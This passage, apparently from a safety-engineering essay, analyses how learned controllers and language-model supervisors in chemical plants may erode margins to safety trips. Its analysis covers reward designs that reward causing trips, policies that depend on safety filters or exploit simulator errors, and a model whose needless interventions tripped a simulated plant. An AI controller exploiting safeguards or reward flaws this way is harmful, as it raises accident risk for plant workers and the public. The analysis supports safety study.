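One option is to end the run. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, note that this discourages violations implicitly, since the policy loses all the reward it would have earned later. The size of the loss depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much less each later step counts than the one before. With a constant reward $r$ per step, the policy loses about

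$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With one-minute steps, a trip counts as a loss of 100 minutes of profit when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 minutes when $\gamma = 0.999$. If a restart really takes 12 hours, or 720 minutes, the first value understates the loss and the second overstates it. The engineer may have chosen $\gamma$ for reasons unrelated to restarts.

Ending the run when the plant trips can even reward the controller for causing a trip. If the controller minimizes a sum of costs, as in Bloor and colleagues' formulation, and every step adds a positive cost, a run that ends early has a lower total. The best policy might then be to trip the plant as soon as possible, unless the designer adds a penalty for tripping.

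The designer can instead subtract a fixed penalty for each trip. Whether this keeps the pressure down depends on the break-even penalty. On the example vessel, the higher pressure earns €450,000 more a year and raises the demand rate from one in ten years to one a year:

$$\text{extra trips per year} = 1.0 - 0.1 = 0.9$$

$$\text{break-even penalty} = 450{,}000 / 0.9 = 500{,}000 \text{ euros per trip}$$

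With any smaller penalty, 27.9 bar remains the better choice. If a shutdown costs €200,000 in lost production, a penalty equal to that cost will not change the pressure at which the controller runs the plant.

Adding the expected cost of an accident makes little difference. The SIF fails on one demand in 50. Suppose that the relief valve fails on one in 100 and a rupture costs €100 million. Each demand then carries an expected accident cost of

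$$0.02 \times 0.01 \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 20{,}000 \text{ euros}$$

The full penalty is now €220,000, still less than half of the break-even value, but the expected frequency of a rupture has risen from once in 50,000 years to once in 5,000. Companies usually limit that frequency directly, and a price per trip enforces the limit only if the price is calculated to do so.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) studies a scheme in which a backup controller takes over whenever the policy proposes an action that is too risky. The training algorithm treats each takeover as the end of the run and adds a penalty. The paper proves that if the policy always has another action available that would not trigger the backup, even a tiny penalty ensures that the best policy never triggers it. If there are situations in which every action triggers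 the backup, the best policy may still enter them despite a finite penalty, because the rewards earned on the way can outweigh it.

The example vessel is in the unfavorable case. If the controller can move only the outlet valve and the line downstream blocks, no move will keep the pressure below 30 bar. The controller affected the outcome earlier, when it chose the pressure from which the rise would start, and that choice earned extra profit every day until the line blocked.

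A simulator is most likely to encourage trips if it lets the run continue after a trip with no loss of reward. The simulated SIF closes the feed, the pressure falls and the feed reopens. The trip then limits the peak pressure in every disturbance that would otherwise make a high target risky, so the best policy may run at 29.9 bar and use the SIF as part of its pressure control. An engineer could create this problem by accident by adding the trip logic to the simulator for realism but leaving out the restart.

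These treatments affect only the trips that occur during training. If each run covers one day, a demand that occurs once in ten years appears in about one run in 3,650, and only if the simulator includes the fault that causes it.

### Policies trained behind a safety filter

Robotics researchers have studied a problem similar to the free rescue in policies trained with safety filters. A safety filter is software that checks each action a policy proposes and, if the action would lead to a violation, replaces it, usually with the nearest safe one. They worry that a policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it.

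Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this on a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but its position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the task pushed it against them, much as profit pushes the pressure in the example vessel. They trained some policies without a safety filter and others with one, adding a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction the filter made. They tested every policy with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

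| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the best return under the filter, trained with a penalty weight of 1, could hardly do the task without it. A weight of 10 lowered the filtered return very little and eliminated the drop in average return when the filter was removed. All the policies still broke the limits when they flew without the filter, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept this dependence on the filter because they assume it will always be running, and they recommend never removing it.

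Oh and colleagues address the related concern that filters reduce performance. They prove that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks a limit. The proof assumes a perfect filter, one that replaces every action that could lead to a state where a violation might become unavoidable and leaves every other action unchanged. Any safe policy runs the same with this filter as without it, and no policy can cause a violation while the filter is in place. The best achievable reward is therefore the same for filtered policies as for safe policies without a filter.

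Their tests on a simulated car are consistent with this. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency maneuver, and let the action through only if the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations during training, and the final policies trained with it matched or beat those trained without a filter. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without a filter.

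*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later extended the result to harder tasks. In one, simulated four-legged robots raced for each other's touchdown line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. The policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their matches, more than any of the eight alternatives. Adding the same filter afterwards to policies trained without it made most of them safer but didn't make them strong players, because they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept overriding them. In a version with one attacker and one defender, policies trained on runs that ended at each violation won 68.1% of games without the filter and 46.0% once it was added.

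The theory in Wu and colleagues' paper also assumes perfect filters. Their filter was a learned approximation, and the policies trained with it got through 90.0% of the touchdown games without a violation. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a 99.95% safety rate for a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep clear of a protected area while walking. The robot's reward contained no safety term, and the robot kept 97% of the return it could earn without a filter. The paper states that the no-loss result guarantees nothing about the deployed controller, because the filter used only approximates the perfect one.

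### Why a plant trip makes a poor safety filter

The no-loss result is reassuring for a software filter that is close to perfect, but much less so for an SIS. The proof assumes a perfect filter, so it does not account for how often the filter acts. A policy that triggers the filter every minute is rated as highly as one that never does, if both earn the same reward. On the example vessel, the number of demands matters a great deal because the SIF fails on one in 50. Two controllers could earn the same profit while one left the relief valve to limit the pressure ten times as often as the other.

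Dependence is also more dangerous when the filter can fail without anyone noticing. A hidden fault disables the example SIF for a week or so each year, and during that time a policy that had come to rely on the trip would be like the drone with its filter removed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues can recommend that the filter always stay on, but a plant's owners can't guarantee that a shutdown valve will always work, because it may have seized.

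The two devices also intervene differently. A safety filter uses predictions and may change a control move only slightly, often long before the system reaches a limit, whereas a SIF shuts off the feed completely when the measured pressure crosses 30 bar. The drone's policy could learn from small corrections because its penalty grew with their size. The plant's policy gets no such warning as it approaches a trip, because the SIF makes no smaller corrections first.

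Oh and colleagues advise engineers to train and deploy with the most permissive filter available, since a stricter one may rule out actions that are both safe and profitable. Applied to a plant trip, this advice would let the controller use the whole range up to 30 bar, including the margin reserved for the operator's response, which would be unnecessary only if the filter were perfect. The advice fits better if the filter is separate software in the BPCS with a limit well below the alarm, so that the SIF is rarely needed.

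### What learning adds

Optimizers were running plants close to their limits long before reinforcement learning. Conventional MPC is often paired with a calculation that picks the most profitable steady operating point within the limits, and that point may lie on several limits at once. On the example vessel, a conventional optimizer with a limit of 28 bar and the same fluctuations as the old controller would have taken the pressure to 27.07 bar. Human operators also run plants closer to their limits when managers want more output, but they have to deal with the alarms that follow, so many probably leave more room than the written limits require.

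Learning can remove that informal margin. Pan and colleagues describe how a policy may begin by copying an existing controller and then continue training in simulation and on the plant. At first it would reproduce the existing controller's margin. If further training rewards only profit within the written limits, an unwritten margin just lowers the reward, and the policy will gradually lose that margin.

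Learning can also keep a controller near a limit for longer. As a plant ages, a fixed model becomes less accurate, and engineers may widen the back-off or switch the optimizer off. Bloor and colleagues cite a scheme in which reinforcement learning keeps updating the model inside an economic MPC controller to follow changes such as a catalyst losing activity. If the updates work, engineers have less reason to move the plant away from the limit.

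Errors in the simulator can also reduce the margin to the trip setting. Suppose the simulator predicts the peak pressure after a disturbance to within 0.3 bar, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. An optimizer that compares thousands of operating strategies will tend to favor those for which the predicted peak is too low, because they appear to allow a higher target. The chosen strategy is therefore likely to have less margin than the simulation shows. Conventional MPC has the same weakness, but a flexible policy trained over millions of simulated steps has many more chances to exploit such errors.

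Finally, the limit can become harder to change. In conventional MPC, the 28 bar limit is a number in a table, which an engineer can change to 26. A policy that learned its limit from penalties stores it only implicitly, in the weights of a neural network, so changing it may require retraining. This depends on the design, however. Pan and colleagues' controller uses separate networks to predict how much each action would violate each limit, and adds the back-off to that prediction when choosing an action, so the back-off remains a number that an engineer can inspect.

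## What learned controllers have done near limits in plants and simulations

The clearest test of this argument would compare a plant's margins and number of demands for some years before and after it installed a learned controller. The published accounts of the three industrial projects below give savings, hours of operation and product quality, but not the distance to a trip setting, the demand rate or the number of trips. Simulation studies do report peak pressures, crossings and trips, but few of them train a controller for profit.

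### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The longest record comes from a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators used to adjust two valves there about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while replacing as much steam as possible with waste heat. Conventional control had never fully solved the problem, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, which sells the learned controller.

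Yokogawa and ENEOS trained the controller by reinforcement learning on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and entered the ones they accepted. The controller then moved the valves itself for 35 days in early 2022. Operators never took over manually, and all product met specification. After a maintenance shutdown, the field test resumed and ran for most of a year. In a joint press release, Yokogawa and ENEOS claimed that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control, and announced the controller's formal adoption (Yokogawa, 2023). In 2026 an ENEOS manager said the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems.

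One published number is relevant to the margin between normal operation and a trip. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like 2%. They don't give the alarm or trip levels. If the high-level trip were 20% above the target, a 5% rise would cover a quarter of the distance to it, but if the trip were 6% above, the same rise would cover five-sixths.

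ENEOS also had little reason to move the level towards a trip. People chose the target level, and the savings came from the source of the heat. The staff want the narrower band to reduce the operators' workload, and don't mention raising the target. The column shows that a learned controller can run for years on a real plant, but it hardly tests what happens when profit keeps rising up to a limit.

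Four years is also a short time in which to measure a demand rate. Suppose the column had placed no demands at all on its level trip in that time, which neither company has claimed. If demands come at random at a constant rate of $r$ per year, the probability of seeing none in four years is

$$e^{-4r}$$

and this falls to 5% only when $r$ reaches 0.75. Four clean years would therefore still be compatible with a demand every 16 months. For the 35-day test, the same calculation gives 31 demands a year. A record without "model-related" problems is weaker still, because it could leave out a trip that the plant blamed on something else.

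ENEOS kept its alarms and interlocks (automatic protective shutdowns) active, put rule-based limits on the controller and let operators switch it off. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether to switch it off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature*, a Yokogawa vice president says the task had needed manual intervention around the clock and that afterwards the operator "did not need to do anything". This reduces the operators' workload, but it also means fewer people are watching how close the level runs to its alarm.

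### Fadhili and Evonik

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents control the unit that uses an amine solution to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) claims they cut amine and steam use by 10% to 15% and power use by around 5%, made operation steadier, and reduced manual interventions. The company calls these initial results and says a detailed evaluation is still under way.

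Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade article that largely repeats the vendor's claims, adds that engineers tested in simulation how the agents handled boundaries and left the plant's interlocks fully intact. It doesn't say which boundaries, or how close the agents came to them. With intact interlocks, the trips should work as well as before, but this doesn't show how often the process now reaches the trip settings.

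The savings also don't show whether the agents ran the plant closer to a trip. Using less amine and steam may leave the treated gas closer to its acid gas limit, but that is normally a quality limit, not a trip setting. The agents might also have saved material just by reducing fluctuations, which would let the plant run with less excess amine without getting closer to any trip.

In November 2026 the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that Evonik's C4 chemicals business had put learned models into live operation in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. The models only recommend operating conditions, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything. The models combine process physics with machine learning, draw on more than a million simulations and produce recommendations within seconds. On a column that separates 1-butene, average daily steam use fell by 6% after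 a dashboard based on the models came into use in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification.

Comparing the 6% with the 40% at ENEOS can't show how much human review reduces the improvement, because the columns and the starting points differ. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the models' results to its control systems. If it records now how far each column runs from its alarms, it can later check whether that distance shrinks once operators no longer approve each change.

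### Cooling systems

Cooling gives some evidence from outside the process industry. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments on two commercial buildings, in which a controller chose twelve setpoints at a time as well as switching equipment on and off. An ensemble of learned models predicted each constrained quantity, such as a temperature. The controller kept only the actions for which the prediction plus an allowance for uncertainty stayed within the limit. In simple form, the rule is

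$$\mu + k\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction of the ensemble, $\sigma$ is the disagreement among its models, $u$ is the limit and $k$ sets the degree of caution.

This has the same form as the back-off for ordinary fluctuations, but here $\sigma$ measures the models' uncertainty, which tends to shrink as they are trained on more data. In the example vessel, with a limit of 28 bar and $k = 2$, the controller may plan for up to 27 bar if the models' predictions disagree by 0.5 bar. If more data reduces the disagreement to 0.1 bar, it may plan for up to 27.8 bar under the same limit and rule. A margin measured in the first month could therefore be quite different from the margin a year later.

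The survey does not count Google's data center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because public primary sources don't establish that the controller was more than predictive control. Other data center research comes from benchmarks such as *LC-Opt* (2025), which covers liquid cooling and scores controllers by the share of time that groups of servers spend between 20°C and 40°C. One learned controller that could not adjust individual valves scored worse than the rule-based baseline, while designs that coordinated their decisions more centrally did progressively better. Servers held at 39.9°C all year score the same as servers held at 30°C, so the score doesn't show whether a controller saves energy by running close to the upper limit.

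The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected unsafe actions after the policy proposed them. This method had far fewer thermal violations than reward shaping, which penalizes violations during training, and still saved substantial power. The result fits the earlier calculation that a penalty keeps a controller away from a limit only if the penalty exceeds the profit from running there.

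### A reasoning model on the Tennessee Eastman process

The most detailed evidence on margins comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, with 41 measurements and 12 controls. Interlocks shut it down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa (30 bar) or 175°C, or if the level in any of three vessels goes out of range. The interlocks act on the true values in the simulation and never fail, so they trip on every demand and never spuriously.

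In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) placed a general-purpose language model above a plant's ordinary control loops. The model ran when an alarm sounded and at regular checks, at most 12 times in a 48-hour episode. It could change setpoints within fixed ranges, switch on existing protective controls, run one of four prepared procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown. It could not move a valve directly. Software checked each proposal, and for most actions the check included simulating the next six hours. The model was not trained on the task, but it could query a simulator before acting.

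The 39 episodes consisted of 13 scenarios, each run with three different patterns of measurement noise. In 15 episodes, a disturbance would trip the plant under basic control. In another 15, basic control was sufficient on its own, and in the other nine the plant had to change its product mix.

| Controller | Trips in 39 episodes | What tripped |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 15 | Reactor pressure |
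| Full conventional control | 0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort (primary model) | 0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 1 | Stripper level |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | Stripper level |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | |

The contrast between 15 trips and none should be read with care because it depends on how Alhazmi set up the test. He made the basic controller by taking a published control strategy for this plant and switching off the loops that correct the mix of reactants and those that cut production near a limit. He then set the disturbances so that the basic controller would trip in all 15 episodes and the full strategy would never trip. The language model could switch both sets of loops back on. A simple table of rules with the same powers also avoided the trips, though it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 episodes, compared with all 15 for the primary model.

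Over the 15 dangerous episodes, the mean peak pressure was 2,774 kPa under the primary model, 226 kPa below the trip, and 2,797 kPa under full conventional control, 203 kPa below it. The model also ran the reactant feed about 19% lower than the conventional controller did.

The conventional controller came closer to the trip than the AI controller did, on the same plant with the same disturbances and noise. This is evidence against the idea that an AI controller always runs a plant closer to its limits. Alhazmi's explanation is that engineers had tuned the conventional controller for the plant's economics, while the model's instructions ranked safety first and economics last and forbade trading a higher goal for a lower one. The result is consistent with the argument that the objective determines the margin.

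This result is much weaker evidence about a controller trained for profit. Few plant owners would accept giving up almost a fifth of the feed for long to gain an extra 23 kPa of margin. Alhazmi suggests adding an instruction to restore production once the plant is safe, which would probably use up some of that margin.

The study also measured peak pressure during upsets, not the pressure at which a controller would hold the plant for months. The model acted mostly after alarms, and the ordinary loops set the normal operating point. All the evidence comes from one simulated plant, and Alhazmi makes no claim about safety integrity levels. None of the 15 dangerous episodes had a trip, but even if the episodes were independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%. They were five scenarios repeated three times, so the uncertainty is larger.

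The three trips under the other configurations were all on the stripper's level, whereas basic control had always tripped on reactor pressure. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed an imbalance in the reactants as a sticking valve and adjusted setpoints while the stripper overfilled. In another, GLM-5.2 switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, with a similar result. Tracking only reactor pressure would have missed both problems. Each SIF has its own demand rate, and a controller can protect one variable at the expense of another.

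GLM-5.2's other trip came in an episode that basic control could have handled alone. The model reacted to a harmless disturbance by cutting production and moving setpoints until the stripper ran empty, so the model itself caused the demand on the trip system. Across all four configurations, models intervened unnecessarily in 42 of 60 such episodes, and 41 of those interventions did no serious harm. The software checks didn't prevent the trip because each action looked acceptable on its own and the problem built up over many hours.

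### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning studies on the same benchmark have mostly asked different questions. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, trained a policy that adds corrections to a conventional controller's moves. Its reward is simply the negative sum of the distances between measurements and their setpoints:

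$$r = -\sum_i |y_i - y_{i,\text{sp}}|$$

The policy is therefore penalized equally for being 10 kPa above or below the pressure setpoint, even though only one of these is closer to the trip. It is not rewarded for moving the setpoint, so the people who choose it still determine the margin. Abbas and colleagues note that earlier learned controllers had struggled even to match conventional control on this plant, though they report that their own combination did better.

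Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a test for deciding whether a trained policy is safe to deploy, and try it on the Tennessee Eastman process and a simulated paper mill. They score each policy as

$$1 - (0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,t)$$

where $v$ is the rate of constraint violations, $c$ measures the worst outcomes and $t$ is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. In their simulations, 4.4% of the policies approved for deployment turned out to be unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method.

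This score is too loose for a trip setting, because a policy could violate its constraints 40% of the time and still pass if the other two terms were zero. Such a policy would probably do badly on the worst-case term too, but the score doesn't count separate crossings or measure how far the policy stays from a limit. The paper mill's constraints are quality limits on the paper's weight and moisture. When the test is inconclusive, the plant falls back on a conventional controller with constraints tightened by 15%, so the fallback controller has a more cautious margin than the learned one.

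In a more direct experiment, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (*PC-Gym*, 2024) trained two policies to follow changes in the concentration setpoint of a simulated reactor whose temperature had to stay between 321 K and 327 K. One policy was rewarded only for tracking the setpoint, while the other was also penalized for breaking the temperature limits.

| Controller | Reported violation probability |
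|---|---|
| Policy without a penalty | 0.0727 |
| Policy with a penalty | 0.0003 |
| Conventional optimizer with perfect foresight | 0.0000 |

The paper defines this probability as the share of runs that contain a violation. But it reports 50 runs, so the smallest nonzero share would be 0.02. The figures fit much better as shares of time steps. If each run had 60 steps, as elsewhere in the paper, 0.0727 would be 218 of 3,000 steps and 0.0003 would be one step.

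This difference would matter a lot on a real plant. The 50 runs cover about 21 hours of simulated operation, so if the limit were a trip setting, a single violation in that time would mean roughly one shutdown a day. A plant in steady operation should do better, because the runs included deliberate setpoint changes, but 0.0003 alone isn't enough to tell how much better.

The penalized policy was also more cautious than the limits required, and it tracked setpoints less closely than the optimizer did. Imperfect training had left this unintended margin, which better algorithms or longer training could remove without any change to the limits.

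In a separate test, Bloor and colleagues used different algorithms to train two policies on changes in inlet temperature between 330 K and 370 K. The more aggressive policy controlled the reactor better within that range. When the inlet temperature jumped to 375 K, however, it overreacted and caused a large spike in the reactor's temperature, and the gentler policy did better. A controller that handles familiar disturbances well enough to run close to a limit may therefore handle unfamiliar ones badly.

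### Operating exactly on a limit

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, studied a simulated distillation column in which a language model proposed new purity targets every five minutes. A software gate simulated 30 minutes ahead under each proposal and blocked any that would break one of nine limits. The model reached new targets faster than conventional MPC under some difficult conditions, but it was much worse at rejecting disturbances, with roughly ten times the accumulated error. A supervisor this poor at rejecting disturbances would need a larger back-off than the system it replaced.

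In the main set of 250 simulated cases, the gate intervened 590 times. Rosenthal attributes 534 of these interventions, about nine in ten, to people having set the column's normal specification exactly on one of the limits, where even well-behaved operation could be blocked. Until Rosenthal added a small tolerance, rounding errors of about one part in a hundred million were enough to make the gate treat a normal starting state as a violation. Not all the interventions were needless, since the gate also corrected 318 harmful proposals.

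## How the demand rate grows as the margin shrinks

None of these studies counted demands on the same plant at two different margins, so the rate of increase has to be calculated. According to Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a white paper on safety calculations, control, alarms and operators normally keep demands on the safety system years apart. With the figures below, demands on the example vessel's safety system are years apart at 24 bar, but no longer so at a pressure less than 2 bar higher.

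### Crossings from ordinary variation

In the 1940s, S. O. Rice worked out how often a randomly varying electrical signal crosses a fixed level. Masoliver and Palassini (2023) go through his argument in *Counting of level crossings for inertial random processes*. The argument applies equally well to a pressure, though only upward crossings count as demands.

Take a very short time $\Delta t$. If the pressure is rising at $y$ bar per minute, it will cross the trip setting $u$ in that time only if it is already within $y\,\Delta t$ of it. The probability of this is $p(u,y)\,y\,\Delta t$ for each small range of $y$, where $p(u,y)$ is the joint probability density of the pressure and its rate of change. Adding up over all rising rates and dividing by $\Delta t$ gives the number of crossings per unit of time:

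$$\nu = \int_0^\infty y \, p(u,y) \, dy$$

Two assumptions turn this into a simple formula. The variation must be stationary, which means that its statistics stay the same over time, and it must be Gaussian, which means that it follows a normal distribution. The pressure and its rate of change at any one moment are then independent, so the joint density splits into two normal curves. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the pressure, $v$ that of its rate of change and $m$ the margin between the average pressure and the trip setting, the integral becomes

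$$\nu = \frac{v}{2\pi s} \, e^{-m^2/2s^2} = n_0 \, e^{-m^2/2s^2}$$

When the margin is zero, the exponential equals 1, so $n_0$ is the rate at which the pressure rises through its average. Masoliver and Palassini's formula has $\pi$ where this one has $2\pi$, because they count crossings in both directions. *Exact Variance and Fano Factor for Arbitrary Level Crossings* (Rawat, Morone and colleagues, 2026) gives the upward rate directly.

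Suppose the pressure on the example vessel rises through its average once every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, with a standard deviation of 1 bar. This is a much rougher vessel than the one with 0.3 bar in the earlier examples, and its ordinary variation is large enough to cause trips. At 24 bar the margin is 6 bar, and the formula gives

$$52{,}560 \times e^{-18} = 0.0008 \text{ crossings a year}$$

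or about one in 1,250 years. Because the margin is squared in the exponent, each bar makes an enormous difference. Moving from 24 to 25 bar multiplies the rate by about 245, and moving from 25 to 26 multiplies it by another 90.

A one-in-a-thousand chance constraint allows 526 minutes a year beyond the limit. With the same $n_0$, the formula divides that time into about 440 separate crossings, each lasting a little over a minute. If the limit were the trip setting, the constraint would allow more than one demand a day.

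### Adding upsets

Ordinary variation leaves out the occasional larger disturbance, such as a customer downstream suddenly taking less gas. Suppose there are ten of these upsets a year, and that their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 bar. About 37% of them then exceed 1 bar and 5% exceed 3 bar. The number that reach the trip setting each year is

$$10 \, e^{-m/b}$$

where $b$ is the mean size, here 1 bar. Adding the two parts gives the demand rate:

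| Average pressure | Margin to trip | From ordinary variation | From upsets | Demands a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bar | 6 bar | 0.0008 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 39 years |
| 25 bar | 5 bar | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.26 | 4 years |
| 25.5 bar | 4.5 bar | 2.1 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 5 months |
| 26 bar | 4 bar | 17.6 | 0.18 | 17.8 | 3 weeks |

Moving from 24 to 26 bar multiplies the demand rate by about 700. The total demand rate exceeds one per year once the margin falls below about 4.7 bar, and the SIF then no longer counts as a low-demand function under IEC 61511.

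The main cause of demands also changes, from upsets at 24 bar to ordinary variation at 26 bar, and in each case it accounts for nearly all of them. An engineer who estimated the demand rate from past trips at 24 bar would therefore learn almost nothing about the trips to expect at 26 bar.

The demand rate from upsets grows much more slowly as the margin shrinks, by a factor of 2.7 for each bar lost. The table understates this rate because it assumes that every upset starts from the average pressure. Some start when the pressure is already high, and allowing for this multiplies the upset column by about 1.65.

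Some faults cause a demand whatever the margin. An outlet that blocks and stays blocked will take the pressure to 30 bar from any starting point unless someone intervenes, so such equipment failures add the same number of demands in every row. If they happened once in ten years, the total at 24 bar would be 0.126 demands a year instead of 0.026, and moving to 25 bar would multiply demands by 3 instead of 10. On a plant with very smooth control and frequent equipment failures, running closer to the trip may barely change the demand rate, although it still leaves less time to respond.

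The ordinary part is very sensitive to the standard deviation. If the true standard deviation at a 5-bar margin were 1.1 bar instead of 1, the rate would be 1.7 crossings a year instead of 0.2. By contrast, a 10% error in $n_0$ would change the rate by only 10%. The table therefore gives a good idea of how the demand rate grows, but its second digit is unreliable for a real plant.

### The alarm stops working as a warning

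The alarm is at 28 bar, 2 bar below the trip, so ordinary variation reaches it far more often:

| Average pressure | Margin to alarm | Alarms a year from ordinary variation | Roughly | Ordinary alarms for each upset alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bar | 4 bar | 18 | One every 3 weeks | 96 |
| 25 bar | 3 bar | 580 | 1.6 a day | 1,170 |
| 26 bar | 2 bar | 7,100 | 19 a day | 5,260 |

Nearly all of these alarms clear by themselves. When the pressure averages 26 bar, it is above 28 bar for about 2.3% of the year, or 12,000 minutes, so each of the 7,100 alarms lasts 1.7 minutes on average. An operator who waits a few minutes before acting will be right thousands of times a year, but will probably also wait during a real upset.

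A plant could have this problem and still meet the usual benchmark for alarm systems. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites the limit in EEMUA 191, an industry guide, which is an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. The vessel's pressure alarm would account for only 19 of the 144 alarms this allows each day. The benchmark limits the operator's workload, but it doesn't test whether operators act on the alarms or ignore them. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* gives a more useful test, which is whether every alarm has a defined response and leaves enough time to carry it out. At 25 bar, it is hard to think of a sensible response to an alarm that sounds more than once a day and usually clears in about a minute.

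By general agreement, frequent false alarms make operators less reliable. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* warns that operators become less able to respond correctly and in time as alarms grow more frequent, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists nuisance alarms among the conditions that make human failures more likely. Neither gives a curve for calculating the failure probability at 1.6 false alarms a day. The rate at which the alarm stops counting as a safeguard is therefore a matter of judgment, but counting it as one at 19 false alarms a day would be very hard to defend.

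This matters for the trip because designers may already have counted on the alarm. ISA (2018) explains that a safety study can treat an operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer, and that the SIL calculation may then allow less drastic action from later layers. In Britain, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 in a low-integrity class, and treats one that reduces it further as part of a safety instrumented system. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, a 2013 conference presentation, reports that some companies allow no credit for alarms and others allow a factor of up to 100.

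Suppose the designers of the example vessel assumed that operators would stop nine upsets in ten before the pressure reached 30 bar. At 24 bar, upsets would cause 0.0025 demands a year. If the vessel moves to 25 bar and operators no longer respond to the alarm, upsets cause 0.067 demands a year, 27 times as many. The smaller margin multiplies the rate by only 2.7, and the loss of the alarm response multiplies it by another 10.

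Operators never had much chance of preventing demands caused by ordinary variation. When the pressure swings through its average every ten minutes, it rises from 28 bar to 30 within a few minutes, if it gets there at all, and the fuel-storage guidance allows an operator five minutes just to respond. Raising the alarm to 29 bar would bring the number of alarms at 25 bar back down to 18 a year, but it would also halve the gap between the alarm and the trip, leaving an operator less room to stop a slower upset.

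### The reduced-variation defense

The usual argument for running closer to a limit is that a better controller reduces variation, so the plant doesn't cross the limit more often. AIChE quotes the control engineers' slogan for this, "Narrow the variance, shift the target", and adds that control specialists concentrate on narrowing the variance, while shifting the target is a separate responsibility. A learned controller that chooses its own setpoint does both, which removes a point at which someone could object.

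Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, set out the calculation that companies commonly use to justify new control systems. If the standard deviation falls from $s_B$ to $s_C$, the average can move towards the limit by

$$\left(1 - \frac{s_C}{s_B}\right) m$$

and the variable will still spend the same share of its time beyond the limit. On the example vessel, a controller that cuts the standard deviation from 1 bar to 0.8 could take the margin from 5 bar to 4. Typical assumptions for advanced control are a 50% cut in the variance or in the standard deviation, and Muske and Finegan cite claims of up to 90% for the standard deviation.

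The defense is correct about ordinary variation. Rice's formula depends on $m/s$, and both 5/1 and 4/0.8 equal 5, so the crossing rate stays at 0.20 a year if $n_0$ stays the same. But the upsets are as large as before and now start 1 bar closer to the trip:

| Standard deviation | Margin | From ordinary variation | From upsets | Demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bar | 5 bar | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
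| 0.8 bar | 4 bar | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 bar | 2.5 bar | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 bar | 0.5 bar | 0.20 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

When control improves modestly, demands rise by less than half, as the second row shows. The rule works worse as the improvement grows. After a 90% cut in the standard deviation, the vessel has 24 times as many demands as before, although its pressure trace would look flat.

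The upsets also set a minimum margin. Even a controller with no ordinary variation would have to stay about 3.6 bar from the trip to keep the total at 0.26 demands a year, because at that distance the upsets alone cause that many. The smoother learned controller from the earlier examples, with a standard deviation of 0.03 bar, held 27.9 bar, only 2.1 bar from the trip. Ordinary variation would practically never take it to the trip, but ten upsets a year would cause 1.2 demands. The old controller, at 24 bar with a standard deviation of 0.3 bar, would have had one demand in about 40 years.

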